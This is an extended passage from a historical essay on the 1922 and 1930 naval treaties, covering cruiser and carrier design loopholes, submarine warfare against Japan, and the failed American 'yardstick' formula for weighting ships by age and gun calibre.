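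The US Navy, by contrast, left torpedo tubes off the *New Orleans* class of the early 1930s because war games at its Naval War College suggested that cruisers would rarely get to fire torpedoes. The 1938 essayist still wanted none on new cruisers. If American officers could misjudge the weapon this badly for their own ships, negotiators had little chance of agreeing on its value in tons.

Better fire control, the instruments and calculations that aim the guns, had a similar effect. Doubling a gun's hit rate gives as many extra hits as adding a second gun, without the weight of another mounting and its ammunition and armour. Training needs no tonnage, and the Japanese navy trained intensively for night fighting. Off Savo Island in August 1942, seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer surprised a larger Allied force at night and sank four heavy cruisers without losing a ship in the action. Three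 of the four belonged to the *New Orleans* class, which had much better protection than the first American treaty cruisers. Four of the five Japanese heavy cruisers were of an older type, originally designed for only 7,100 tons.

Surprise and Allied mistakes contributed to the outcome, so one battle cannot show how much the training or the torpedoes mattered. But Sims and colleagues report that American losses around Guadalcanal stayed very heavy until the navy learned to use radar properly and to coordinate its cruisers with its destroyers, both largely improvements in tactics.

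Designers could also prepare a ship to take on more weight later. Japan built *Mogami*'s gun mountings to take 8-inch turrets, and installed those turrets before the war. The American *Erie* class of 2,000-ton gunboats was designed so that the navy could add a 3-inch armour belt in wartime. The General Board wondered whether armour on such a ship broke the letter or the spirit of the treaty, and persuaded itself that it did not.

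### What the limits still prevented

Navies had planned much larger fleets in 1921 than the treaty allowed. The American General Board wanted Britain and the United States to have 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 600,000. The treaty allowed about half that tonnage. Capital ships had grown to almost 50,000 tons, and the treaty limited each one to 35,000. The United States had six battlecruisers under construction and scrapped all but *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. In 1930 the London treaty cut the American 8-inch cruiser programme from 23 ships to 18.

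These comparisons exaggerate the treaties' effect, because governments might never have paid for all the planned ships. Before the Washington conference, some American officers already expected the navy would never finish the battlecruisers, and many politicians did not want to fund them. Some of the savings also went into other ships. The Naval Institute writer argued that the treaty cruiser raised naval spending generally, because navies needed larger destroyers and better-armed carriers to cope with it.

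Still, the limit on size kept ships smaller where a government was willing to pay for larger ones, and Japan built *Yamato* once the limit no longer bound it. The limit also restricted what clever design could achieve. Welding saved about 5 percent of *Deutschland*'s permitted weight, which made room for some extra guns and armour but could not make a 10,000-ton ship a match for a battleship.

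## How naval power moved from battleships to aircraft carriers and submarines

Aircraft and torpedoes could sink a battleship, even though a small ship could not outgun one. Between 1922 and 1942, these weapons took over much of the role that admirals had expected heavy guns to play, and the naval treaties covered them unevenly.

### What the treaties limited

The 1922 figures below come from Foreign Relations of the United States and those for 1930 from NavWeaps.

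| | 1922 treaty | 1930 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy; ships of 10,000 tons or less did not count | Same totals, but every carrier counted, whatever its size |
| Submarines | No total | 52,700 tons each for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan; normally 2,000 tons per boat |
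| Naval aircraft | No limit | No limit |

The normal maximum for a single carrier was 27,000 tons. The three largest tonnage totals equal five, five and three carriers of that size, the same 5:5:3 ratio as for capital ships.

The capital-ship limits forced navies to scrap ships, but the carrier limits were far above what most navies owned and left them room to build more. In 1922 the United States had one small carrier, *Langley*, a converted coal ship. The treaty also classed every carrier built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so its owner could replace it at any time instead of waiting the usual twenty years.

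Delegates at Washington considered limiting aircraft, but their expert committee found no workable way to do it, partly because a country could convert civil aircraft to military use. Britain wanted to abolish submarines and France wanted a large fleet of them, and the conference set no limit on their total tonnage. The 1930 treaty limited each of the three largest navies to a total submarine tonnage only one and a half times that of the largest permitted battleship.

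### Carriers made from other ships

A carrier needs a long, fast hull, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had just required several to be scrapped. The United States used its two permitted conversions on *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*. After the 1923 earthquake wrecked *Amagi*, Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead.

Soon after the London treaty, an American officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute complained that navies had taken aircraft to sea as haphazardly as they had taken guns in the days of the Armada. He counted three American carriers, six British, three Japanese and one French. He wrote that only Britain's *Hermes* had been designed as a carrier, though Japan's *Hosho* arguably was too.

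The 1922 definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones without counting them toward its tonnage limit. Japan planned *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons for this reason. While the ship was still on the slipway, the London treaty extended the limit to small carriers. Since *Ryujo* would now count anyway, the designers added a second hangar so it could carry more aircraft. This made the ship top-heavy, and the navy later had to rebuild it to make it more stable.

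The 1930 treaty closed that loophole but opened another. A ship counted as a carrier only if it was built exclusively to carry aircraft, so a cruiser with guns and a landing deck was still a cruiser. Each of the three largest navies could fit landing decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. For the United States, that was 80,875 tons, enough for eight 10,000-ton ships. According to *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989), naval designers drew up such a "flying deck cruiser" in 1931, with nine 6-inch guns, a 350-foot flight deck and room for twenty-four aircraft. Eight of them would have carried 192 aircraft without counting toward the limit on carrier tonnage.

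Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, wanted to build all eight flying-deck cruisers. Admiral Pratt, the Chief of Naval Operations, and Admiral Bristol, the chairman of the General Board, wanted to build one and test it. President Hoover halted naval construction in 1932, before the Navy had built any. By the time money returned under Roosevelt, Moffett had died in an airship crash. The Navy preferred to spend the money on full carriers and ordinary cruisers, and no treaty navy ever built a flying-deck cruiser.

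Japan made better use of the exemption for auxiliaries, which are support ships not built to fight. The 1930 treaty left them out of its tonnage totals provided, among other conditions, that they were no faster than 20 knots and aircraft could not land on them. In the mid-1930s the Japanese navy built submarine tenders that its dockyards could convert into carriers, and *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* became the carriers *Ryuho*, *Shoho* and *Zuiho*. After leaving the treaty system, Japan also subsidised two large passenger liners, which became the carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo*. Another navy could have counted all these ships correctly during their construction and still underestimated how many carriers Japan would soon have. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October 1942, two of the four Japanese carriers were such conversions.

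The converted ships had drawbacks. *Junyo* could make only about 25 knots, much slower than Japan's best carriers. The conversions should have surprised few people outside Japan, since the Naval Institute officer had already pointed out that navies could easily turn merchant ships into moderately fast carriers.

### Dividing 69,000 tons

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* used up nearly half the American carrier allowance. In 1927 the General Board proposed to spend the rest on five equal ships, building one a year, according to *Carrier Evolution IV*, a history of American carriers. The size of each ship came from a simple sum:

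$$\frac{135{,}000 - 2 \times 33{,}000}{5} = 13{,}800 \text{ tons}$$

The sum leaves out *Langley*, which the Navy could replace at any time. It also uses the listed weight of the two big carriers, although the United States had added the 3,000-ton protection allowance to each. Counting those two at their real weight of 36,000 tons each would have reduced the five new ships to 12,600 tons each.

Small carriers had only just become practical. Before 1927, the bombers and torpedo planes that could threaten a warship were slow, cumbersome and inaccurate against moving targets, and they needed a big flight deck. Then the Navy tried dive bombing with a small Curtiss aircraft, originally a fighter. Price reports that dive bombers hit their target 67 percent of the time in trials, against 30 percent for bombers in level flight. A small carrier could now do serious damage, and Moffett wanted as many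 flight decks as he could get.

By 1930 the Board had changed its mind and wanted carriers of at least 20,000 tons. It planned to use the extra weight for guns, armour and internal compartments to limit flooding, not for more aircraft. Moffett talked the Board into one ship of 13,800 tons, which became *Ranger*. *Ranger* was designed to carry 76 aircraft, so five such ships would have carried 380.

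The Board kept the remaining tonnage in reserve until it could test *Ranger*. Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), a podcast with a historian of the Board, praises the Board's habit of withholding judgment until after experiments. In this case, the important experiment was already under way on two larger carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. By the end of 1931, when *Ranger*'s keel had only just been laid, flying from them had convinced naval aviators that she would be too small to work with the fleet.

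*Ranger*'s main problem was speed. Its design speed was 29.2 knots, but the Navy's war planners wanted at least 32.5 so that a carrier could keep up with its heavy cruiser escorts. A ship's engine power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the extra 3.3 knots would have taken almost 40 percent more power, and the hull had no room for the extra machinery. More powerful boilers would also have needed a tall fixed funnel for their smoke, whereas *Ranger*'s funnels folded down to keep the flight deck clear. Navypedia adds that the ship's small size and badly placed aircraft lifts hampered flying, and that it handled rough seas poorly. During the war the Navy kept it mostly in the Atlantic.

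The officers who met in November 1931 to divide the remaining carrier tonnage still disagreed about what a carrier was for. The head of the Bureau of Ordnance did not want a warship that could not survive damage, and recalled the British battlecruisers of the First World War, whose designers had trusted speed to protect them. Moffett replied that nothing should interfere with carrying aircraft, and that he would give up torpedo protection if keeping it meant carrying many fewer planes. Pratt proposed two carriers of about 20,000 tons and one smaller ship, to match the three divisions of heavy cruisers he was planning. The Board agreed, and the two larger ships became *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. These two and *Ranger* left only 15,400 tons, so the last carrier, *Wasp*, had to be small.

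### How far guns and aircraft could reach

The table compares a battleship with two American carrier air groups. Its figures are round ones, based on the usual specifications of the weapons.

| | Reach | Weight of one salvo or strike |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship with eight 16-inch guns, 1920s | About 17 nautical miles | 7.5 tons of shells |
| *Ranger*'s planned 36 bombers, each with a 500-pound bomb | Perhaps 100 to 150 nautical miles | 8 tons of bombs |
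| Air group of 1942: 35 dive bombers with 1,000-pound bombs and 14 torpedo planes | About 150 to 200 nautical miles | 28 tons of bombs and torpedoes |

The battleship could still deliver more weight than the carrier. It could match the whole 1942 air strike with four salvos in a few minutes, and with about a hundred shells per gun, it could fire some 750 tons before running out. But it could only hit ships within 17 miles. A carrier with ten times the range could attack ships across about a hundred times the area. A battleship 150 miles from a carrier would need more than six hours at 21 knots to bring its guns within range, even if the carrier didn't move.

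Some officers understood this early. In a 1928 lecture that the Naval Institute officer quotes, Lieutenant Commander Leighton told the Naval War College that a 10,000-ton carrier was no match for a gun cruiser at close quarters, but that its greater striking range outweighed this weakness. He was also right about the danger from guns, as two German battleships showed in June 1940 when they caught the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway and sank her.

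Aircraft also helped battleships aim. When navies raised the elevation of their guns, the shells landed so far away that gunners needed an aircraft overhead to report where they fell. Fighters then had to protect those aircraft and drive off the enemy's. The side that won the air fight could aim its heavy guns better, even if its aircraft sank no ships.

Tonnage did not reflect most of the increase in striking power between 1930 and 1942. A large carrier's aircraft weighed only a few hundred tons in total, so replacing biplanes with faster monoplanes that carried heavier bombs hardly changed the ship's treaty weight. *Saratoga* was far more dangerous in 1942 than in 1928, although her listed displacement had not changed.

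### Battleships against aircraft, 1940 to 1942

On the night of 11 November 1940, twenty-one Swordfish biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. They torpedoed three of Italy's six battleships and lost two aircraft. One, the battleship *Conte di Cavour*, never returned to service. *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (1994) calls the raid an epoch-defining event in naval aviation. However, the ships were at anchor, which made them much easier targets than ships at sea.

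The same caution applies to Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941, six Japanese carriers launched about 350 aircraft from some 200 miles north of Hawaii and hit all eight American battleships in port, sinking four. Japan lost 29 aircraft. The Americans raised and repaired two of the four because the water was shallow, which they could not have done in the open ocean.

Three days later, about 85 Japanese bombers and torpedo planes attacked the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Both ships were steaming fast and firing back, and *Prince of Wales* had entered service that year, but both sank and Japan lost only a few aircraft. This was stronger evidence of what aircraft could do to a modern battleship. It did not show that a navy needed carriers to do it, because the aircraft flew from airfields near Saigon. Japan had developed long-range naval bombers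 in the 1930s partly to make up for its smaller treaty allowance of ships, since no treaty limited such aircraft.

Carriers decided the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Aircraft from three American carriers sank four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost *Yorktown*. Japan's battleships, including the new *Yamato*, were too far away to fire at the American fleet. Two of the sunken carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were built on hulls that the 1922 treaty had condemned. The American dive bombers that hit the Japanese ships came from *Enterprise* and *Yorktown*, the two carriers that the General Board had settled on in 1931. The torpedo planes from all three American carriers scored no hits and lost most of their crews, so the strike weights in the table overstate what a strike could achieve in practice.

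### Submarines and Japan's merchant fleet

After the war, the US Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee tried to establish what had sunk each Japanese ship, and published its results in *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947). The table shows each weapon's share of Japanese losses from all causes, using the report's summary figures as reproduced in *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*.

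| American weapon | Warships sunk | Merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 540,192 tons (27%) | 4,779,902 tons (55%) |
| Carrier aircraft | 711,236 tons (36%) | 1,390,241 tons (16%) |
| Surface ships | 277,817 tons (14%) | 43,349 tons (under 1%) |
| Mines | 17,995 tons (1%) | 591,660 tons (7%) |

American submarines account for 50.3 percent of all Japanese tonnage sunk, or 51.6 percent with British and Dutch submarines included. These figures narrowly support the usual claim that submarines sank over half, but they add merchant tonnage, which normally measures a ship's enclosed volume, to warship tonnage, which measures weight. The submarines' 55 percent share of merchant tonnage is better evidence of their importance. HistoryNet notes that the count omits merchant ships of 500 tons or less and some larger ones.

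Surface ships working alone, including all battleships, cruisers and destroyers, sank only 3 percent of the total credited to American forces, even though they were designed to sink other ships with gunfire. Their guns also protected carriers from aircraft and bombarded islands before landings.

Few American planners expected submarines to be so destructive. Price found that the General Board, in its hearings of 1929 to 1933, never discussed Germany's submarine campaign against Allied shipping and took its lessons from gun battles such as Jutland. The Board wanted submarines that could work with the battle fleet across the Pacific, which required long range and endurance. Those qualities later suited attacks on merchant ships near Japan.

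American submarines could attack merchant shipping so freely because their government dropped a legal rule. The 1930 treaty barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless land or another ship was near. This part of the treaty had no expiry date. But obeying it meant surfacing beside a ship that might be armed, and within hours of Pearl Harbor the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The order let submarines attack merchant ships without warning, with no change in the submarines' tonnage.

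The 1930 treaty had allowed Japan the same submarine tonnage as the United States, although Japan had to accept less in every other category. The two countries got very unequal results from that tonnage. Japan reserved its submarines mainly for use against warships and, later, for carrying supplies to isolated garrisons. They sank several important ships, including the carrier *Wasp*, but never seriously threatened American shipping.

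### Whether the treaties caused the shift

In *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute podcast interview about his book of that name, the historian John Kuehn argues that the Washington treaty encouraged innovation. He gives most weight to the clause that froze fortifications in the Pacific. Without strong bases near Japan, the US Navy had to plan a fleet that could cross the ocean, capture islands and repair itself on the way. It worked on floating dry docks, modernised battleships and flying-deck cruisers. Kuehn also says a student's thesis found that the Navy's General Board had a good influence on the design of the fleet submarine, which led to the successful wartime *Gato* class. He attributes these developments partly to the treaty's constraints.

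Braisted records that the Board opposed any limit on the bases that the battle fleet would need on its way across the Pacific. This supports Kuehn's case, since the officers would probably have relied on fixed bases if they had been free to build them, though Congress might not have paid for them.

Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, credits him with proving that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941 even though it froze battleship construction. Whether the Navy was stronger depends on what it is compared with. Without a treaty, the United States might have built more battleships and fewer carriers, but Japan would also have been free to build. A stronger American fleet in 1941 would not by itself show that the treaty improved America's position.

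The Washington Naval Treaty contributed most directly to carrier development by allowing the US Navy to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into carriers. The conversions gave the Navy large, fast hulls when few legislators would have paid for new carriers of that size. Years of practice with the two ships' big air groups then shaped *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

The argument that the treaties pushed money from battleships into carriers is weaker. The United States could not begin new battleships in the 1920s and had 69,000 tons of unused carrier allowance, just over half its total, yet it did not lay down *Ranger* until 1931. Congress was reluctant to pay for warships of any kind. *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* followed only when Roosevelt's government paid for them with public works money meant to create jobs.

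Because so much allowance was unused, the carrier cap can hardly have slowed the US Navy in those years either. It began to matter once the Navy had money to build, when the little tonnage left determined the size of *Wasp*. The cap constrained Japan sooner. After *Akagi*, *Kaga* and *Ryujo*, Japan had enough tonnage left for two carriers of about 10,000 tons each if it also planned to replace the old *Hosho*. It declared *Soryu* and *Hiryu* at roughly that weight but built them several thousand tons heavier. Once the limits lapsed, it laid down *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku* at over 25,000 tons each.

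Progress in aircraft owed less to the treaties. Civil aviation and land-based air forces helped pay for more powerful engines and metal airframes, and would have done so under any naval agreement. Until aircraft improved, more carriers would not have helped much. Price says that around 1930 every member of the General Board still believed aircraft could not sink a battleship and valued carriers mainly for scouting. Kuehn rejects the idea that the Navy undervalued air power between the wars. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because scouting and spotting were a large part of what the aircraft of the 1920s could reliably do.

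Britain and the United States had the same carrier allowance but used it very differently. Hone and Mandeles (1987) point out in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that the British, American and Japanese navies all had to absorb new technology under smaller budgets and arms treaties. Britain began with a clear lead. The U.S. Navy credits it with the world's first carrier, *Furious*, and by the Naval Institute officer's count it had twice as many carriers as the United States around 1930. By 1941 the Americans were ahead in carrier aircraft and in the number each ship could operate.

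Much of the difference came from how the two navies handled their planes. The Americans parked aircraft permanently on the flight deck, so a carrier could take more than its hangar held (Naval Gazing, 2025). The British kept theirs in the hangar, a practice that dated from when aircraft were more fragile. Naval Gazing (2024) connects Britain's choice of armoured hangars to these smaller air groups, since it made sense to protect the few aircraft each ship had. *Illustrious*, at 23,000 tons, was designed for 36 aircraft, while *Yorktown*, at 19,900 tons, carried about 80, more than two and a half times as many per ton.

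Control of the aircraft also mattered. From 1918 until the late 1930s, the Royal Air Force was responsible for Britain's naval planes, though its main interest was bombing from land. The US Navy had its own Bureau of Aeronautics under Moffett. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) examines why the carrier revolution succeeded in the US Navy and went less well in the Royal Navy, and stresses how technology, operations and organisation interacted. Both countries had the same treaty limit, so it cannot explain the difference.

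Japan had been allowed only three-fifths as much carrier tonnage as Britain or the United States, yet in December 1941 it was the only navy that had combined six carriers into a single striking force. The caps affected how large its carriers were and when it built them, but had little influence on how well it used them.

In 1937, the first year without a limit on the number of battleships, Britain, the United States and Japan all laid down new ones. This suggests that the treaties had not convinced their admirals that carriers were replacing battleships.

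## Attempts to replace tonnage with a combined index of naval strength

Some officials in the 1920s understood that fleets of equal tonnage could differ greatly in strength. Their governments discussed two alternatives to the Washington method of limiting each class of ship by tonnage. France wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage, which it could divide among ships as it chose. This treated a ton as equally valuable in every ship. Later, the United States proposed adjusting each ship's tonnage for its age and guns, so that negotiators could compare unlike ships on one scale. This required deciding how much age and guns should count.

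### One total or separate limits

In 1926, naval experts met in Geneva as part of the League of Nations' Preparatory Commission, which was drafting a general disarmament treaty. France and its European allies argued for a single limit on total tonnage. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted a separate limit for each category, such as battleships, carriers and submarines, but the majority of the naval subcommittee disagreed with them. That July, according to Hansard (1926), the First Lord of the Admiralty confirmed to the House of Commons that the subcommittee had made tonnage the only test for comparing navies, whatever types of ship they owned. He agreed that this conflicted with the principles of the Washington treaty. Britain's representative signed the minority report, and the decision did not bind any government.

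A single total suited small navies, because a country with little money might want mostly submarines, or a ship that fitted no standard class. Spain's delegation later pointed out that some navies had to build ships outside the standard classes to save money. A single total would also have removed most of the incentive to build ships just outside a category. Japan, for example, would have gained nothing by planning the carrier *Ryujo* to be small enough not to count.

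The main argument for categories was that they made a rival's fleet more predictable. Under a single total, a country could use the tonnage of one 35,000-ton battleship to build seventeen 2,000-ton submarines, which would threaten Britain in a different way. Italy, which also wanted a single total, offered to announce the characteristics of each new warship six months before laying the keel. This would have given rivals some warning, but they might already have used their tonnage on ships unsuited to meeting the threat.

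The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) describes a compromise that France proposed in 1927. Each country would declare the total tonnage it thought it needed for its security, the total it meant to reach while the treaty lasted, and how it would divide that second total among four categories. It could later move tonnage between categories with a year's notice.

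The Commission's draft treaty of December 1930 adopted the same basic arrangement, with tighter rules on transfers. A navy of up to 100,000 tons (an illustrative figure) could move tonnage freely among its surface ships. Above that size, the larger a navy's total tonnage, the less it could transfer. Italy would have let navies convert submarine tonnage into destroyers and small cruisers, but not the reverse. The United States assumed that the sliding scale would not apply to countries that had signed the Washington and London treaties, an exemption that would have covered the largest navies. The disarmament conference that met in 1932 failed to complete the draft, so it never came into force.

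### The cruiser deadlock

Britain and the United States both defended categories against the French, but they could not agree on how to categorize cruisers. Those with 8-inch guns, usually of 10,000 tons, became known as heavy cruisers, and those with 6-inch guns as light cruisers. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted large ships with long range, while Britain wanted many ships, most of them smaller, to patrol its trade routes.

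At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, the Americans proposed that Britain and the United States each be limited to a single total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for all cruisers. The US Navy's General Board opposed separate limits for heavy and light cruisers because they might oblige the United States to build small cruisers it did not need. This was essentially the French argument applied to a single class of ship. Britain wanted two categories, with a strict limit on heavy cruisers. It also claimed 70 to 75 cruisers, which Admiral Jones calculated would total 600,000 tons. The Americans raised their proposed limit to 400,000 tons, but the conference ended on 4 August without agreement.

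In 1928 Britain and France tentatively agreed on a plan to limit heavy cruisers and leave light ones unrestricted. The General Board called it "totally unacceptable".

### The yardstick

Braisted recounts that Jones proposed a formula at a State Department meeting in February 1929. It expressed the value of a light cruiser as a fraction of a standard ship, the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. On 22 April, the American delegate Hugh Gibson offered the Preparatory Commission a similar idea. He still thought limits by category were the simplest and fairest method, though he admitted they did not measure strategic strength exactly. But he said his government would accept the French compromise as a basis for discussion, and would consider a formula for "equivalent tonnage" that took account of a ship's age, displacement and gun calibre.

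Price says that Gibson spoke without consulting anyone in the Navy Department, which is compatible with Braisted's account. Jones had retired in 1927, the Secretary of the Navy apparently did not know about Jones's discussions at the State Department, and nobody seems to have told the General Board about Gibson's proposal in advance.

The next day, Hoover told reporters in *The President's News Conference* (1929) that tonnage was only one of five or six relevant factors and "does not represent the fighting strength of ships". He asked them not to quote him. TIME reported that Gibson had an algebraic formula ready and would show it in confidence to any government that asked, but that the Commission adjourned without debating it. Gibson probably had little more than an outline, because in June Hoover was still asking Jones to devise a formula.

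By then Britain had a new Labour prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, who accepted that the two navies should be equal. The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, sent him proposals through Charles Dawes, the ambassador in London. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), a State Department telegram of 11 July, contains the first detailed version. Stimson chose displacement, guns and age for the yardstick, and said they might need different weights in different categories. He left out protection, speed and living conditions because they were "entirely relative to the other factors". He did not expect the result to be a "mathematical nicety". In late July another State Department telegram with the same title made the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns the standard. Stimson now thought the only two technical questions left were the discounts for age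 and gun calibre.

Leaving out speed and protection had some logic, since designers working within a fixed tonnage had to trade one against the other. But that reasoning assumes that all designers are equally good. *Salt Lake City* and *Wichita* had almost the same displacement and the same calibre of gun, so at the same age they would have had the same value under the yardstick, although *Wichita* was much better protected. The formula also ignored the number of guns, so fifteen 6-inch guns would have counted the same as eight.

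### A worked example

Jones proposed the formula

$$E = D \times A \times G$$

where $E$ is the ship's value in equivalent tons, $D$ its displacement, $A$ a factor for age and $G$ a factor for gun calibre. He reduced the age factor by two percentage points a year, which produces his figure of 60 percent after twenty years, against the General Board's 50. He valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun.

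Take a ten-year-old light cruiser of 7,000 tons. Jones's age factor is 0.80, which gives

$$7{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.96 = 5{,}376 \text{ equivalent tons}$$

If the Board's 50 percent also came from a steady yearly loss, the ten-year factor would be 0.75 and the ship would count as

$$7{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.96 = 5{,}040 \text{ equivalent tons}$$

The steady loss is a simplification. The formula that the Board actually recommended on 1 August had no gun factor, and its age factor followed a curve:

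$$A = 1 - \frac{(n-2)(n+7)}{K}$$

Here $n$ is the ship's age in years and $K$ is a constant from a table that the Board supplied. Price does not print the table, but $K$ must be 972 for a twenty-year-old ship to keep half its value. On this curve a ship loses value slowly at first and faster later, so it keeps 86 percent at ten years.

| Method | Age factor at ten years | Gun factor | Equivalent tons |
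|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 0.80 | 0.96 | 5,376 |
| Board's 50 percent, with steady ageing and Jones's gun factor | 0.75 | 0.96 | 5,040 |
| Board's own formula, with $K$ = 972 | 0.86 | None | About 6,020 |

The Board valued old cruisers less than Jones did, yet its formula gives this middle-aged ship 12 percent more value than his does. Such differences mattered across a whole fleet. Britain eventually asked for 339,000 tons of cruisers. If those ships averaged ten years old, lowering the age factor from 0.80 to 0.75 would reduce their value by about 17,000 tons, more than the tonnage of one and a half heavy cruisers.

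### Why nobody could settle the weights

The gun factor was even harder to justify than the age factor. Jones rated the 6-inch gun highly, at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because its crew loaded it by hand and could fire it faster than the power-operated 8-inch gun. Price gives rates of nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 6-inch shell weighs about 42 percent as much as an 8-inch shell. Comparing the guns by shell weight would therefore give a factor of about 0.42, while comparing them by weight fired per minute would give about 1.27. Jones's figure reflected his view that the 6-inch gun was just as effective at normal battle ranges. It was less useful at long range or against thick armour, so the right factor depended on the range and target an officer expected.

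The General Board had raised a broader objection in July. It said that a navy's strength depended on the tasks of each class as well as the combined strength of its ships, and that no formula could easily include those tasks. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board recommended using only age and displacement, since anything more would lead to "complexity and disagreement on evaluation".

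The Americans also had a good idea of the result they wanted before they chose the weights. In his late July telegram, Stimson said his rough calculations gave each navy a theoretical cruiser strength of 200,000 to 250,000 tons in 1936, low enough for the United States to reduce its building programme. In August, the Australian Press Association's *Reduction of Sea Power* relayed a New York Times report that negotiators would probably reconcile the two sides by giving a low value to cruisers used mainly for policing the seas. A low value would let Britain keep more light cruisers without appearing stronger than the United States, even though a ship that policed a trade route in peacetime could also fight in a war.

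Jones and the Board also kept their values secret from the British. Stimson had originally planned for Britain and Japan to draw up yardsticks too, and for the three governments to compare them. Without the American values, MacDonald's advisers could not check how the Americans rated British ships or dispute a particular weight.

### The White House meeting

By early September, Britain had reduced its claim from 60 cruisers to 50, 15 of them heavy. MacDonald would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, but the General Board had wanted 23 and then came down to 21.

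MacDonald's objection was partly about Japan, which would demand heavy cruisers in proportion to the American number. He calculated that 23 American ships would allow Japan 16, one more than Britain, while 18 would allow it 13 at most. These figures fit the 10:7 ratio Japan sought, not the 5:3 ratio of the Washington treaty. A formula for comparing American and British ships could not solve this problem.

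On 11 September 1929 President Hoover summoned the Board, Jones, Stimson and the Secretary of the Navy, Charles Adams, to the White House. The only contemporary record Price found is a memorandum by the Board's secretary, Captain Ghormley. The Board believed MacDonald had abandoned the yardstick, and it presented a report that did not use one. It asked for 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers and 58,500 tons of new light cruisers.

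Hoover replied that the yardstick was still necessary and told Ghormley to apply it. Using age and displacement, Ghormley calculated that the United States would equal Britain with 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omahas* and five new light cruisers. The Board had wanted to leave out the gun factor because nobody would agree on it. Adding it reduced the number of new light cruisers needed from five to four and a half.

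The yardstick as a whole made a larger difference. Price was puzzled that the Board's report gives a total of 315,500 tons when the ships it lists add up to much more. The figures make sense if each *Omaha* counts as 7,050 tons, because the listed ships then add up to exactly 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's total. Replacing the 58,500 tons with five new 7,000-ton ships brings the total to exactly 315,500. The Board amended its report that evening, and probably changed the total but not the list. If so, the yardstick gave the US Navy 23,500 fewer tons than equal tonnage would have. American cruisers would be newer than Britain's and more of them would be heavy, so the US Navy would need fewer tons to reach the same score.

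Hoover rounded the new light cruisers down to four and asked whether 21, ten and four were the correct numbers for parity under the yardstick. The officers said yes. Admiral Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations, then told Hoover that the Board had finished its last study of the cruiser question.

That afternoon Adams brought the Board Stimson's draft telegram telling London that the Board accepted these figures as parity. The members denied this, saying they had only confirmed the arithmetic and did not think it showed that the two fleets would be equally strong. Late in the evening they agreed to 21 heavy cruisers and five new light ones. Hoover said he saw no cause for confusion. Stimson later recalled that Jones had at one point dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

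Within a week Hoover turned to another naval adviser, Admiral Pratt, who thought war with Britain was impossible and saw more use for light cruisers than the Board did.

### The return to plain tonnage

At the London conference in February 1930, Stimson himself spoke of "the futility" of the yardstick. Jones answered that it was meant only for specific building programmes at a particular time. Such a formula could be used to settle one agreement, but would have been a poor basis for comparing ships that nobody had designed yet.

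The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did not use a combined index. Negotiators divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or smaller, and gave each navy a tonnage limit for both groups, as figures from NavWeaps show.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships |
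| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Total | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |

Britain had won the argument over dividing cruisers into heavy and light classes. The Americans got three more heavy cruisers than Britain but less total cruiser tonnage, and the treaty set no rate for trading heavy cruisers against light cruiser tonnage. It allowed navies to transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, ton for ton, up to ten percent of the limit for the category that received it. No navy could transfer tonnage into heavy cruisers. The United States also got Britain and Japan to confirm in writing that a navy could replace an old cruiser only with one from the same subcategory.

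In the treaty's one weighted exchange, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. If a heavy cruiser weighs 10,000 tons, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.66 tons of heavy cruiser, far less than Jones's gun factor suggested. The negotiators probably based this rate on the gap between the American and British cruiser totals, not on a judgement about guns. The American total was 15,500 tons lower, and adding a third of that gap, about 5,166 tons, to the 10,000 tons of a heavy cruiser gives 15,166. If the United States had made all three exchanges, its cruisers would have totalled 338,998 tons, almost exactly the British figure.

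### What the yardstick achieved

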